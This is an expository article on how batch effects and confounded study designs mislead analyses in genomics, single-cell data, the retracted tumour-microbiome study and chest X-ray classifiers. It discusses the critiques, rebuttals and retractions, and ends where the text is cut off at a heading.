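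Anyone with a table of labels and batches can calculate the ratio or run the random-number test before believing a list of genes. A ratio near 1 suggests that this fault is small, but it doesn't rule out others. The original ComBat paper demonstrated the program on 30 samples in three batches, with treated and control samples in the proportions 6:2, 3:4 and 9:6. The ratio is 0.95, so the variance is only about 5% too small. Yet Nygaard and colleagues found 1,003 differing probes (the spots on a chip that each measure one gene) after ComBat, and 377 when they included batch in the test instead. Small changes in p-values can greatly change the number of probes on such a list. Li and colleagues point out that the third batch consisted of repeat measurements of samples from the other two, so the 30 samples weren't independent.

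### The dispute over repeat measurements

In *Letter to the Editor response*, Towfic, Kusko and Zeskind (2016) accepted that correcting for batch effects before testing can overstate significance, but they disputed the finding that only 11 genes differed. Nygaard and colleagues had averaged the two strips of each microarray. Towfic and colleagues kept the strips separate and used models that allow for repeat measurements of one sample. With the chip included as a batch term, they found 1,474 differing probes. Two other models gave 1,749 and 1,968. They concluded that the difference between the drugs was robust.

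Better use of the data is unlikely to explain such a jump. A second strip reduces measurement error, but it adds no information about how another culture of cells would respond to the drug. When every sample has exactly two strips, a model that treats them as repeats of one sample should give nearly the same test as averaging them. The extra genes more likely come from the different preprocessing, or from models that overstate the number of independent observations.

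When Li and colleagues reran the comparison, they found 1,928 genes that differed between the two drugs using ComBat, but none using their own method, which accounts for the side effects of correction. They acknowledge that other models show differences in these data. The drugs may well affect some genes differently, but the number of genes found depends so heavily on the analysis that this experiment can't settle the question.

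### What the remedies cost

Nygaard and colleagues recommend spreading the groups evenly over the batches from the start. If it's too late for that, they advise leaving the data uncorrected and including batch in the final test, as they did to get the 11 genes.

This works only if the final analysis accepts a batch term. Many analyses don't, and a study with several stages may have to handle batch differently in each. Correcting first is more convenient, so it remains common. *Clarifying the scope and capabilities of ROTS in differential expression analysis* (2026) describes it as widely used. The paper corrects for batch before testing because this works with any two-group statistic, even though the method it discusses can take batch directly.

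Li and colleagues' alternative keeps the ComBat step and corrects the test. All the corrected values in a batch are correlated because they share the same estimation error, and Li and colleagues calculate an approximate correlation matrix from the table of labels and batches. They then use this matrix in generalised least squares, a form of regression for correlated data, to compute standard errors that account for the correlation. The calculation needs the inverse of the matrix, which doesn't exist because subtracting the batch estimates removes some of the information in the data, so they add a small amount of artificial noise to the matrix.

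Their simulation of the bladder cancer design had 20,000 genes, of which 2,000 truly differed. The table gives the share of unchanged genes that each method wrongly reported at the 5% level and, in brackets, the share of truly differing genes that it found. The shifts between batches were small in both columns. In the right-hand column, the batches also differed strongly in noise.

| Method | Similar noise in all batches | Very different noise |
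|---|---|---|
| No correction | 33.3% (97.3%) | 22.6% (93.1%) |
| Batch in the test | 5.1% (98.5%) | 8.1% (90.0%) |
| ComBat, then ordinary test | 18.3% (99.6%) | 3.4% (98.2%) |
| ComBat, then test for correlated data | 4.8% (98.6%) | 0.6% (94.0%) |

With similar noise, both remedies work. ComBat with an ordinary test listed 3,264 genes at a nominal false discovery rate of 5%, but 1,286 of them (39%) were false positives. With the repaired test, the list had 2,001 genes, of which 75 (4%) were false positives.

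When noise differs greatly between batches, a batch term in the test is no longer enough, because it corrects only the shift. The repaired test becomes too strict and misses genes that plain ComBat finds. Its results also depend on how much artificial noise is added. Li and colleagues recommend a range, and with a value far below it, the method found as few as 18% of the differing genes in some settings.

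### Predicting a label nobody knows yet

ComBat needs each sample's label to preserve the label effect. A researcher comparing two groups has those labels, but a diagnostic model has to work for patients whose diagnosis is still unknown. If a patient comes from a new hospital, that hospital's measurement shift is also unknown. Measuring more of its patients gives an estimate of the shift, but if many of them are sick, the effect of the disease may look like an instrument fault.

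The problem is easy to miss during development, when all the labels are at hand. Many researchers correct the whole dataset first and split it into training and test parts afterwards. This is a form of leakage, in which information from the test set gets into the model or its inputs. The labels of the test patients have helped to determine their corrected measurements, so the test no longer resembles the model's future use. (In a study of microbial DNA in tumours, a normalisation step wrote the cancer types into the data.)

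*Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates* (Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi, 2014) measured how much this can mislead. The researchers split real gene-expression data at random into two equal groups, so that no gene truly differed between them, and added a batch effect. Their classifiers were wrong half the time on new data, as they should have been. But as batch and group became more confounded, the cross-validation error fell, reaching zero when the confounding was complete. Applying ComBat to the whole dataset before cross-validation, with the labels included, didn't remove this bias when the confounding was intermediate or strong.

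Under complete confounding, they had to run ComBat without the labels, and cross-validation then often gave error rates far above 50%. This happened because the correction had made the two groups' averages equal for every gene. Suppose each group has six members and an average of zero for some gene. If four members of one group happen to average +0.1 in the training part, the two in the test part must average −0.2, so the pattern the classifier learns in training is reversed in the test.

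ComBat improved the classifiers when some genes truly differed and the confounding was mild, but it didn't make cross-validation more trustworthy in the confounded designs.

In *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) tested a variant of ComBat on brain scans and intensive-care records. They chose the patients so that the label depended strongly on the site. For example, one site supplied 100 patients with dementia or mild cognitive impairment and 10 healthy people, and another supplied the reverse.

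| Correction | Age from a brain scan (average error in years) | Dementia or mild impairment (AUC) | Survival of sepsis (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| With labels, before splitting | 3.8 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Without labels | 15.9 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| With pretended labels | 4.1 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Leaving the labels out avoids the leak but removes most of the signal. The age model predicted the overall average age for everyone.

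The last row is Nieto and colleagues' method. It corrects each test patient's data once for every possible label, as if that label were true, and runs a first model on each version. A second model, which has learned how the first model's outputs differ between right and wrong labels, combines those outputs into a final prediction. The method doesn't leak because it never uses the true test labels.

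Its good scores still don't show that it recognises age or disease better. In the age experiment, the four sites covered separate age ranges, from 19–26 at one to 61–79 at another. Judging by the spread of ages at each site, a rule that identified only the site and guessed its average age would be off by about 3.5 years, less than any error in the table. When Nieto and colleagues balanced the labels across sites, their method's AUC for sepsis was 0.71, against 0.72 with no correction. None of the corrections made a meaningful difference in any balanced experiment.

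Earlier simulations with real breast cancer data also suggest that batches do little harm to prediction when the labels are balanced. The models predicted from gene expression whether a tumour had oestrogen receptors. Training on one batch and testing on another lowered accuracy by at most 6 percentage points, compared with testing on the same batch. The researchers then trained on receptor-negative tumours from one batch and receptor-positive tumours from the other. Accuracy stayed high for new tumours with the same combinations of batch and label, but dropped sharply for the opposite combinations.

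Discarding the genes that varied most with batch helped clearly in one dataset and slightly in the other. But the researchers identified those genes using samples in which both labels occurred in both batches, and a completely confounded study has no such samples. A list from another study wouldn't work either. When the researchers marked the 60% of genes that varied most with batch in each of two studies, 36% of all genes were on both lists, which is the overlap expected by chance.

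A blood test for breast cancer had the same problem with real data. *Tumour-educated platelets for breast cancer detection* reports a clear batch effect between hospitals in RNA measured from blood platelets. Correcting it made the two classifiers worse, as one would expect if they partly relied on the hospital. In a new group of 37 patients and 36 healthy women, the classifiers had AUCs of 0.55 and 0.54. Training on corrected data raised this only to about 0.63.

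*Ten quick tips for ensuring machine learning model validity* warns that whenever a method normalises samples together, a patient's prediction can depend on which other patients are in the group.

### Over-correction in single-cell data

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures gene expression in each cell separately. Researchers group the cells into clusters that correspond to cell types and then look for genes that differ between clusters. A batch effect can split one cell type into two clusters, so batch correction is routine, and many programs do it.

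Antonsson and Melsted (2025), in *Batch correction methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses*, evaluated eight batch correction methods with a test similar to the random-number check. They randomly assigned each cell in real datasets to one of two invented batches. There was no batch effect to remove, so a good method should have left the data almost unchanged.

Several methods changed the data a great deal. In one set of blood cells, 154 of the 2,000 genes tested differed between two types of immune cell when the test included the invented batch. After correction with either of two popular methods, MNN and Seurat, over 800 did. In cells from the small intestine, the count rose from around 200 to around 1,900 after MNN, Seurat or ComBat. For comparison, Antonsson and Melsted also discarded half of the sequencing reads from one batch in each of two datasets. Only ComBat and Harmony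 disturbed the clusters less than that loss did.

The false differences came mainly from altering the expression values. When Antonsson and Melsted used the corrected data only to form clusters and tested for differences on the original values, much of the problem disappeared. They recommend this approach, with batch included as a term in the test, which is in effect Nygaard and colleagues' advice applied to single cells.

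They also recommend Harmony, the only method that did well in all their tests. Harmony doesn't change the expression values, and it corrects less where the batches are already well mixed. But a test without real batch effects can't show what a method does when a biological difference resembles one. *scCobra allows contrastive cell embedding learning with domain adaptation* (2025) reports such a case, with normal and perturbed T cells. On a scale where values near 0 mean little risk of over-correction, Harmony and Seurat scored above 0.35, and the paper's own method, scCobra, scored 0.04. Scanorama scored 0 but failed to bring cells of the same type together.

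Batch correction is hardest when a cell type occurs in only one batch, because type and batch are then completely confounded for those cells. A method that mixes the batches thoroughly tends to merge them with another type. *scDecorr* (2026) presents a method that deliberately mixes less to keep them separate, but it doesn't always remove as much of the batch effect as competing methods do.

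## Predicting cancer type from microbial DNA

In The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a single centre sequenced every sample of some cancers, so for those cancers, cancer type is confounded with sequencing centre, as with a cell type that occurs in only one batch. Researchers who pool the data have good reason to correct for the centre, but the correction can make the cancers easier to tell apart. Critics found this fault in a study that seemed to predict patients' cancer type from traces of bacteria and viruses.

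A few cancers have known microbial causes. Human papillomavirus (HPV), for example, causes almost all cervical cancer. Poore, Kopylova and colleagues reported in *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (*Nature*, 2020) that most major cancers have their own microbial signature. They used 17,625 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), covering 33 types of cancer, and trained classifiers to tell each type from all the others. Most of the classifiers were 95 to 100% accurate. Other classifiers worked from blood samples, even for patients with early-stage cancer. Members of the team started a company to commercialise the work.

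### From sequencing reads to a classifier

A sequencing machine produces millions of short genetic sequences, called reads. TCGA had already compared its reads with the human genome. Poore and colleagues took the 7.2% that didn't match and compared them with 59,974 microbial genomes. This gave them a table of the number of reads in each sample from each of 1,993 genera (groups of related species).

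The samples came from 191 collection sites, mostly hospitals, and eight centres had sequenced them. The table showed strong batch effects. The team used a two-step procedure called Voom-SNM to remove them.

Voom puts the counts on a logarithmic scale and adjusts for the total number of reads. In its standard form, a genus with *r* reads in a sample with *R* microbial reads gets the value

y = log₂((r + 0.5) / (R + 1) × 10⁶).

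The 0.5 is there because zero has no logarithm.

The second step, SNM, is a supervised normalisation, in which the user lists the differences to keep and those to remove. Poore and colleagues chose to keep differences between seven sample types, such as primary tumour, blood and normal tissue. They chose to remove the effects of sequencing centre, machine, collection site, formalin preservation, and whether DNA or RNA was sequenced. SNM estimates all these effects together and subtracts the unwanted ones, much as ComBat does when the user includes the labels.

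Cancer type was on neither list. Poore and colleagues couldn't set SNM to preserve it because some cancers were completely confounded with a sequencing centre. SNM therefore never received the cancer types, but it did receive each sample's centre and collection site, which partly reveal cancer type.

The team then trained the classifiers on 70% of the normalised samples and tested them on the other 30%. They also split the raw data in half, normalised each half separately, and tested the models from one half on the other. The scores hardly changed, but both halves contained the same mixture of centres and cancers, so this check has the same weakness as any random split.

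### Human reads counted as bacteria

Some of the genera the classifiers relied on were odd. The review *Rethinking the tumor microbiome* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most important genus for recognising bladder cancer was *Leucothrix*, which lives mainly on seaweed. For prostate cancer it was *Ignicoccus*, which lives in hot vents on the sea floor.

Because of genera like these, Gihawi, Ge and colleagues re-examined the original reads in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023). They downloaded 1,255 samples of bladder, breast, and head and neck cancer, and compared the supposedly non-human reads with a newer and more complete human genome. On average, between 1.4 and 3.3 million of these reads per sample were human.

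These reads became "bacteria" because of the microbial genomes in the database. Many were drafts, and some drafts contain stretches of human DNA that got in by accident. The database didn't include the human genome, so a human read that matched such a stretch had no better match and counted as bacterial. Gihawi and colleagues counted again with complete bacterial genomes and the human genome in the database. These are the average numbers of reads per sample in 156 bladder cancer samples, for the three genera that had been the most abundant:

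| Genus | Poore and colleagues | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| *Streptococcus* | 560,000 | 36 |
| *Mycobacterium* | 411,000 | 6 |
| *Staphylococcus* | 241,000 | 266 |

They confirmed the cause in one bladder tumour. When they compared its reads with a database of only *Streptococcus* genomes, including draft genomes, about 1.4 million pairs of reads matched, and 98% of the matching reads also matched the human genome. Adding the human genome to the database cut the matches to 10,792.

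A classifier can still predict cancer type from human reads mislabeled as microbial if the number of these reads differs between cancers. Some of that difference may come from how the data was collected. TCGA had matched its samples to one of two versions of the human genome, depending on when it processed them, and the average read length was 67 letters for the bladder samples and 98 for the breast samples. Both the genome version and the read length could affect how many human reads remain after filtering.

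### A virus with no reads

The second fault was in the normalisation. *Hepandensovirus*, a virus that infects shrimp, was the most important feature for recognising adrenal cancer in the most strictly filtered version of the data. Only one of the 17,625 samples had any reads from it. That sample had two reads and wasn't an adrenal tumour. Normalisation still gave 71 of the 79 adrenal tumours the same value, 3.078874655. Only 77 other samples had a value that low or lower.

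A classifier can exploit this with a single rule that labels a sample adrenal cancer if its value is 3.078874655 or less. The rule finds 71 of the 79 adrenal tumours (90%) and wrongly flags 77 of the other 17,546 samples (0.4%), which gives an AUC of about 0.95. The same happened with other genera. For a virus with no reads in any head and neck sample, the normalised values of the 70 normal tissue samples were lower than those of the tumours.

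Gihawi and colleagues didn't know exactly where the normalisation went wrong. Zhu and colleagues suggest the cause was that cancer types were spread unevenly across the centres. Ten types, including adrenal cancer, came only from the University of North Carolina, and Washington University had only four.

Subtracting batch averages can separate groups that had the same values, as in the earlier example with three groups. This can happen even when the correction is given only the centres, not the cancer types, and even when every count is zero. Suppose centre 1 sequences equal numbers of adrenal and breast tumours, centre 2 sequences only lung tumours, and no sample contains the virus. The samples still differ in their total number of microbial reads, so Voom's formula gives their zeros different values. The correction then subtracts each centre's average, 3.98 at centre 1 and 5.64 at centre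 2.

| Cancer | Centre | All microbial reads | Virus reads | After Voom | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adrenal | 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 5.64 | 1.66 |
| Breast | 1 | 100,000 | 0 | 2.32 | −1.66 |
| Lung | 2 | 10,000 | 0 | 5.64 | 0 |

The adrenal and lung tumours had the same value until the correction separated them. Their new values depend on which other cancers each centre happened to sequence, so they would be no use for recognising an adrenal tumour from somewhere else. (The real adrenal values came from data with a different scaling in the first step, so this formula doesn't reproduce them.)

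### A test on nothing but zeros

To find out how much such values could contribute, Gihawi and colleagues reduced the original table to a part that held no information because every count was zero. They kept only genera found in fewer than 50 samples, then dropped every sample with a read from any of them, which left 16,567 samples and 170 genera.

They then replaced each zero with the value for the same sample and genus in the published normalised data. The strictly filtered version covered 66 of the 170 genera, and 12,803 of the samples were primary tumours. They ran Poore and colleagues' own code on this table to train a classifier for each of 32 cancers.

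The median sensitivity was 0.94 and the median specificity was 0.90. For 14 of the 32 cancers, the AUC was at least as high as the one Poore and colleagues had published. With a specificity of 0.90, a classifier for a cancer that makes up 1% of the samples would produce about ten false positives for every true positive. Some classifiers did far better. For example, 91% of the tumours that one classifier labelled as ovarian cancer were ovarian cancer.

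The raw counts for these genera are the same in every sample, so a classifier trained on them could only guess. Because the test used the original samples, labels and training code, normalisation must have introduced the differences in these columns that the classifiers used to tell the cancers apart.

Austin and Korem (2025) object in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features* that a normalised zero can legitimately carry information about the rest of its sample. The information that entered the zeros was therefore not necessarily the cancer type. In the example above, the adrenal and breast tumours already differ after Voom, which uses only each sample's own reads.

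Austin and Korem, who had both worked on the original team's 2024 defence, demonstrated this with the centred log-ratio, a common transformation that divides each value *x* by the geometric mean *g* of its sample and takes the logarithm:

clr(x) = ln(x / g).

They simulated 100 samples in two groups with different geometric means and included one genus absent from every sample. After they replaced each zero with a tiny number, the transformed values of the absent genus separated the groups perfectly. The transformation processes each sample separately and doesn't use labels, so it can't leak anything. It also produced differences between groups in three of the four real examples that Gihawi and colleagues gave, including the adrenal one.

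This is a fair objection to calling the table free of information, but it doesn't support the original interpretation, and Austin and Korem say that their work doesn't validate Poore and colleagues' findings. A summary of the whole sample is not evidence about a shrimp virus. If most of the reads behind that summary are human reads mislabelled as microbial, it may not be much evidence about microbes either. The identical value in 71 tumours is also hard to explain this way, since two samples rarely have exactly the same geometric mean unless they have very few reads. A stricter version of the test would replace all the counts with random numbers, as in the check on ComBat, keep the real centres, collection sites and cancer types, and run the whole pipeline again. Any success in predicting cancer type would then have to come from leakage.

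### The original team's defence

In *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024), the original team pointed out that the cancer types were never an input to the normalisation. They then trained separate classifiers on the raw and normalised counts within each of seven sequencing centres. The two sets of classifiers had equivalent AUCs and relied on similar genera.

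This is good evidence that the normalisation wasn't the only thing separating the cancers, because the raw counts weren't normalised, and differences between centres can't help a model tell cancers apart within one centre. But these are the same raw counts that Gihawi and colleagues had found to be mostly human reads. A single centre also receives tumours from many hospitals, each with its own mixture of cancers. Sepich-Poore and colleagues didn't leave out whole hospitals for testing, so a hospital's contaminants could still have indicated the cancer type. Their negative controls don't rule this out. The scores fell when they shuffled the labels, but shuffling breaks the link between cancer and hospital as well as any link between cancer and microbes.

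They accept that cancer types were unevenly spread across centres and hospitals, and that correcting for centre and hospital could in theory have indirectly added information about cancer type to the data. They consider the practical effect minimal because classifiers performed equally well on the raw and normalised data within each centre. That comparison is weak evidence about the classifiers in the original paper, which were trained on all the centres together and so could use differences between centres to predict cancer type.

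Sepich-Poore and colleagues found human sequence in only 583 of the 59,963 microbial genomes they checked in their database, about 1%. When they removed all 145 affected genera, the scores within each centre stayed about the same. However, even a small amount of contamination can produce enormous counts. As Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, the contamination usually consists of sequences that occur many times in the human genome, so a single one in a bacterial genome can match hundreds of thousands of human reads. The search probably also missed some contamination. A more sensitive method that Sepich-Poore and colleagues developed for the same paper found twice as many contaminated genomes in another of their databases.

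The original team attributes the drop in microbial counts to the newer human genome, which didn't exist in 2020, rather than to the database. In their test, filtering out reads that matched this genome reduced the microbial counts by a factor of about 25 on average, even with the critics' database. This matters for judging whether anyone made an avoidable mistake in 2020, but it doesn't make the original counts more accurate, because the removed reads matched the human genome.

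Finally, they redid the analysis. They filtered the reads against several human genomes, cleaned a new database, kept only microbes that passed strict checks, and used a batch correction designed for microbial data. A classifier choosing among 24 cancers had an average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 79% for tumours and 75% for blood samples. With the critics' pipeline, the figures were 83% and 78%. The cancers still differ in these data after much better filtering, but the samples are the same, so differences between hospitals and in handling could still contribute.

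### The retractions

*Nature* retracted the 2020 paper on 26 June 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. According to the notice, which Retraction Watch reproduces, expert reviewers considered the criticism and the reply, and confirmed that some findings were affected and that the corresponding conclusions were no longer supported. By the time of the retraction, other papers had cited the study 610 times, and it had been key to forming the start-up Micronoma.

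More than a dozen studies had reused its data. One, published in 2022, predicted patients' survival and response to drugs from the microbes in their tumours. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew it after they reanalysed their data with an updated pipeline and couldn't reproduce the results (*Retraction Note*, 2025).

### Do tumours have microbes of their own?

A bad classifier can't settle this question either way. Two large studies from September 2025 and a 2026 comparison give better evidence, though their findings don't entirely agree.

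Ge and colleagues, from the same group as several of the 2023 critics, first released their study as a preprint. It covers all 5,734 whole-genome samples then available in TCGA, from 25 types of cancer. Where they could compare their counts with those of the retracted paper, half of the old counts were at least 56 times too high. They did find some microbes with known links to cancer, such as HPV, which was abundant in most of the cervical tumours. But they found no evidence of a community of microbes in any type of cancer, and they suspected that most of the common species were contaminants. The most frequent fungus was baker's yeast. Steven Salzberg, the senior researcher, called it one of the most common contaminants in sequencing laboratories, according to ecancer.

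They left out TCGA's RNA data, which had made up nearly three quarters of the samples in the 2020 study. The laboratories had selected RNA molecules with a long tail of one repeated letter, and bacterial RNA doesn't have such tails, so any bacteria in these data are almost certainly contaminants. Yet Sepich-Poore and colleagues had reported a balanced accuracy of 92% on RNA data from a single centre. Some viruses make RNA with these tails and could account for part of that accuracy. To the extent that the classifier used bacteria, its accuracy suggests that contamination alone can distinguish cancer types.

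Ma, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability*, compared Ge and colleagues' results with the cleaned data from the 2024 defence. They recorded which species each pipeline found in each of 24 cancers. For 19 or 20 of the cancers, depending on which pipeline they started from, one pipeline's profile was more like the other's profile of the same cancer than its profiles of different cancers. They conclude that the signatures are biological and not artefacts of processing.

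The result makes it unlikely that the choice of software created these signatures. But 1,808 of the 2,327 tumours were in both datasets, and both pipelines analysed the same sequencing data. If a hospital or laboratory contaminated a tumour sample before sequencing, both pipelines would detect the contaminant, so their agreement doesn't show whether a microbe lived in the tumour or got into the sample later. Ma and colleagues also say that they didn't account for batch effects, because they had too few samples of each cancer.

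Both pipelines detected HPV well, but neither reliably found the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in stomach cancer or hepatitis B virus in liver cancer. They produced 17 and 68 links between a microbe and survival, only four of which they shared. Randomly shuffled data produced about as many links.

Data from other patients are more informative. *The landscape of microbial associations in human cancer* (Gihawi, Wood and colleagues, 2025) studied 8,908 patients with 22 types of cancer in the Genomics England collection. Only colorectal tumours had microbial communities distinct enough to identify the site of the cancer reliably. Predictions of colorectal cancer from the microbes were right 95% of the time, and two independent datasets showed the same pattern. One would also expect a microbial signature in the bowel, which is full of bacteria. The study used a stricter standard than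 Ma and colleagues did, so weaker differences between other cancers may still exist.

One part of the retracted paper had a better design. Poore and colleagues took blood plasma from 69 healthy people and 100 patients with prostate, lung or skin cancer, and processed it in a single batch with blank samples to reveal contamination. Their classifier could distinguish the healthy people from the patients, and most of the cancers from one another. Using a single batch removes differences in processing, but not differences in how clinics collected and stored the blood. These data also went through Voom-SNM. A repeat study would have to recruit patients and healthy people at the same clinics, and test the classifier on blood from clinics that supplied no training data.

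## Pneumonia and COVID-19 in chest X-rays from different hospitals

External tests are easier with chest X-rays than with blood samples because several hospitals have published large X-ray collections. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) wrote that they knew of no earlier study that had checked whether neural networks for reading X-rays work at hospitals that supplied no training data. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a patient-care network in Indiana.

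Signs of pneumonia were recorded for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Mount Sinai's rate was higher partly because its patients were sicker, and partly because the software that read its radiologists' reports counted pneumonia even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

The team trained the same type of network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images, and on both, and tested each version on patients it had not seen. These are the AUCs:

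| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on data from both hospitals has an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test, but within either hospital it does about as well as a model trained there alone. As in the two-hospital example, a model can raise its pooled score by telling the hospitals apart. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient has a pooled AUC of 0.861.

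The pooled AUC of 0.931 therefore overstated the model's ability to recognise pneumonia. The model did at least as well in Indiana as it did within either of its own hospitals, so the drop to 0.815 there doesn't reflect a collapse in that ability. Indiana's AUCs are imprecise because it had only 39 images with pneumonia (the 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885).

The models trained at a single hospital performed worse at the other one. They can't have learned to rely on differences between the hospitals, because each was trained on data from only one. But Mount Sinai's patients were 16 years older on average than NIH's, and the two hospitals labelled pneumonia differently, so the task itself changed.

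### Metal tokens and portable scanners

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones and 95.6% of the Indiana ones.

To find out which parts of an image revealed its hospital, the researchers used the network's last layer, which divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid, and computed a separate prediction for each region. In 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the source as NIH with at least 95% certainty. The corners were especially informative. Radiographers put a metal token there to mark the patient's left or right side, and hospitals use different tokens.

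Covering the tokens wouldn't have been enough to hide the hospital, since most other regions also identified it. Zech and colleagues suspected differences in how the hospitals take, process and compress their images. The region counts somewhat overstate how many parts of the image identify the hospital on their own, because each region in the last layer of such a network also draws on the parts of the image around it.

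Staff bring portable X-ray scanners to patients who are too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so an image that looks like it came from a portable scanner also suggests a sicker patient. About 80% of the Mount Sinai images with a recorded scanner type came from portable scanners, while the Indiana images all came from outpatients.

Even among Mount Sinai's portable images, a network could distinguish inpatient wards from the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so recognising the department could help a model predict pneumonia. The team later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. The emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours, so that air looked white, and carried distinctive text. The team noticed this only when they looked through the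 images by hand. A model that a hospital builds only for itself can therefore have the same problem, because the hospital's data may contain several batches.

### Changing the prevalence

A network can identify the hospital from an X-ray, but a pneumonia model may not use that information. To test whether it does, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the rate was the same for men and women. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

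The third column below gives the AUC of a rule that uses only the hospital, calculated from the percentages in the first two columns.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Hospital alone | Model at the two hospitals | Model in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
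| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did on new patients from the same two hospitals. The best explanation is that the model used the hospital to predict pneumonia. Mount Sinai's pneumonia cases might also be easier to recognise, which would raise the scores in the first two rows, but that wouldn't explain why the score also rose when nearly all the cases came from NIH, where the models generally did worse.

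The evidence that this made the models worse elsewhere is weaker. In Indiana, the AUC fell from 0.732 (confidence interval 0.645 to 0.819) with balanced training data to 0.641 (0.552 to 0.730) in the most extreme case, but the intervals overlap because there were so few cases of pneumonia.

### COVID-19 detectors with a separate source for each label

X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce in early 2020, so many researchers took them from one public collection, which consisted largely of figures from scientific papers and images that doctors had uploaded. They then added X-rays of healthy people or pneumonia patients from older datasets, which completely confounded the disease with the source of the images. The Allen School (2021), the computer science school at the University of Washington, quotes one of its researchers calling this "worst-case confounding", in which a system can learn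 to recognise the datasets without learning anything about the disease.

*A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) lists several such studies. One combined 50 COVID-19 images from the public collection with 50 healthy ones from another dataset and reported 98% accuracy. The healthy images were X-rays of children, so the network may have learned to tell children from adults. A team that collected its own positive and negative images reported a much lower AUC of 0.80.

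DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt detectors of this kind to find out what they had learned. (DeGrave and colleagues published the final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021.) They used two datasets:

| | COVID-19 positive | COVID-19 negative |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408 images from the public collection | 112,120 images from NIH |
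| Dataset II | 1,596 images from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270 images from one hospital in the same region |

Dataset I was built the same way as the datasets in the published studies. Dataset II was meant to be a better case, because the data for both labels came from one region and the same research team had published it. Labels and sources were still completely confounded, and the two halves also came from different periods.

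The models did very well on new images from the dataset they were trained on. When DeGrave and colleagues tested the Dataset I models on Dataset II, the models lost half of their predictive performance. Models trained on Dataset II also did badly on Dataset I, so taking both labels from one region hadn't solved the problem.

They then tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks showed the same drop, so excess model complexity didn't explain it. The drop also persisted when they counted the Spanish patients in Dataset II as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in the image. They tested this because the positive images in Dataset I came mostly from publications and might have shown unusually clear disease, whereas those in Dataset II came from patients with a positive laboratory test, whose lungs might look normal.

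A common remedy is to train a network to produce features that don't reveal an image's source. DeGrave and colleagues point out that this can't work when source and disease are completely confounded, and neither can batch correction of gene data, because removing every trace of the source would also remove the signs of disease.

### Hiding the lungs

COVID-19 shows on a chest X-ray mainly in the lungs. If a network can still recognise COVID-19 images after the lungs are removed from them, it must be using information from the rest of the image.

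Maguolo and Nanni shrank each image until its shorter side measured 360 pixels and covered the centre with a 300 × 300 pixel black square, which hid most of the lungs. They then trained a network to tell which of four datasets an image came from. The AUC was between 0.93 and 0.999 for each pair of datasets. Evening out the contrast and cropping the images to similar proportions did little to stop the network from telling the datasets apart.

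They also trained networks to separate masked COVID-19 images from two of the other datasets, and tested them with negatives from the dataset left out. A fair test should give an AUC of 0.5 when the lungs are hidden. The AUC was 0.36 when the children's X-rays were left out, and 0.68 and 0.62 for the other two datasets. The networks had learned what the two negative datasets looked like and classified almost everything else as COVID-19.

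*Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening* tested several types of network, including one designed for COVID-19. All of them still identified COVID-19 patients with high accuracy after the lungs had been cut out of the images.

The outline of a lung mask could reveal the diagnosis, because pneumonia blurs the edges of the lungs and may make the software that traces them fail more often. *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients* checked for this by replacing the traced masks with rectangles large enough to cover the lungs. The results on the Spanish data hardly changed.

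Hiding everything except the lungs does not remove a signature that covers the whole image, such as a difference in contrast, because it covers the lungs too.

A network trained on X-rays with the lungs masked shows that the dataset's labels can be predicted without the lungs. A detector trained on whole images is a different network, so finding out whether it ignores the lungs requires covering parts of the image while testing that detector. Haynes included such a test in a comparison of two ways to pretrain a network before training it on a small COVID-19 dataset. Networks pretrained on other chest X-rays depended less on the area outside the lungs than networks pretrained on ordinary photographs, and they lost less accuracy on other datasets.

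### Which features the detectors used

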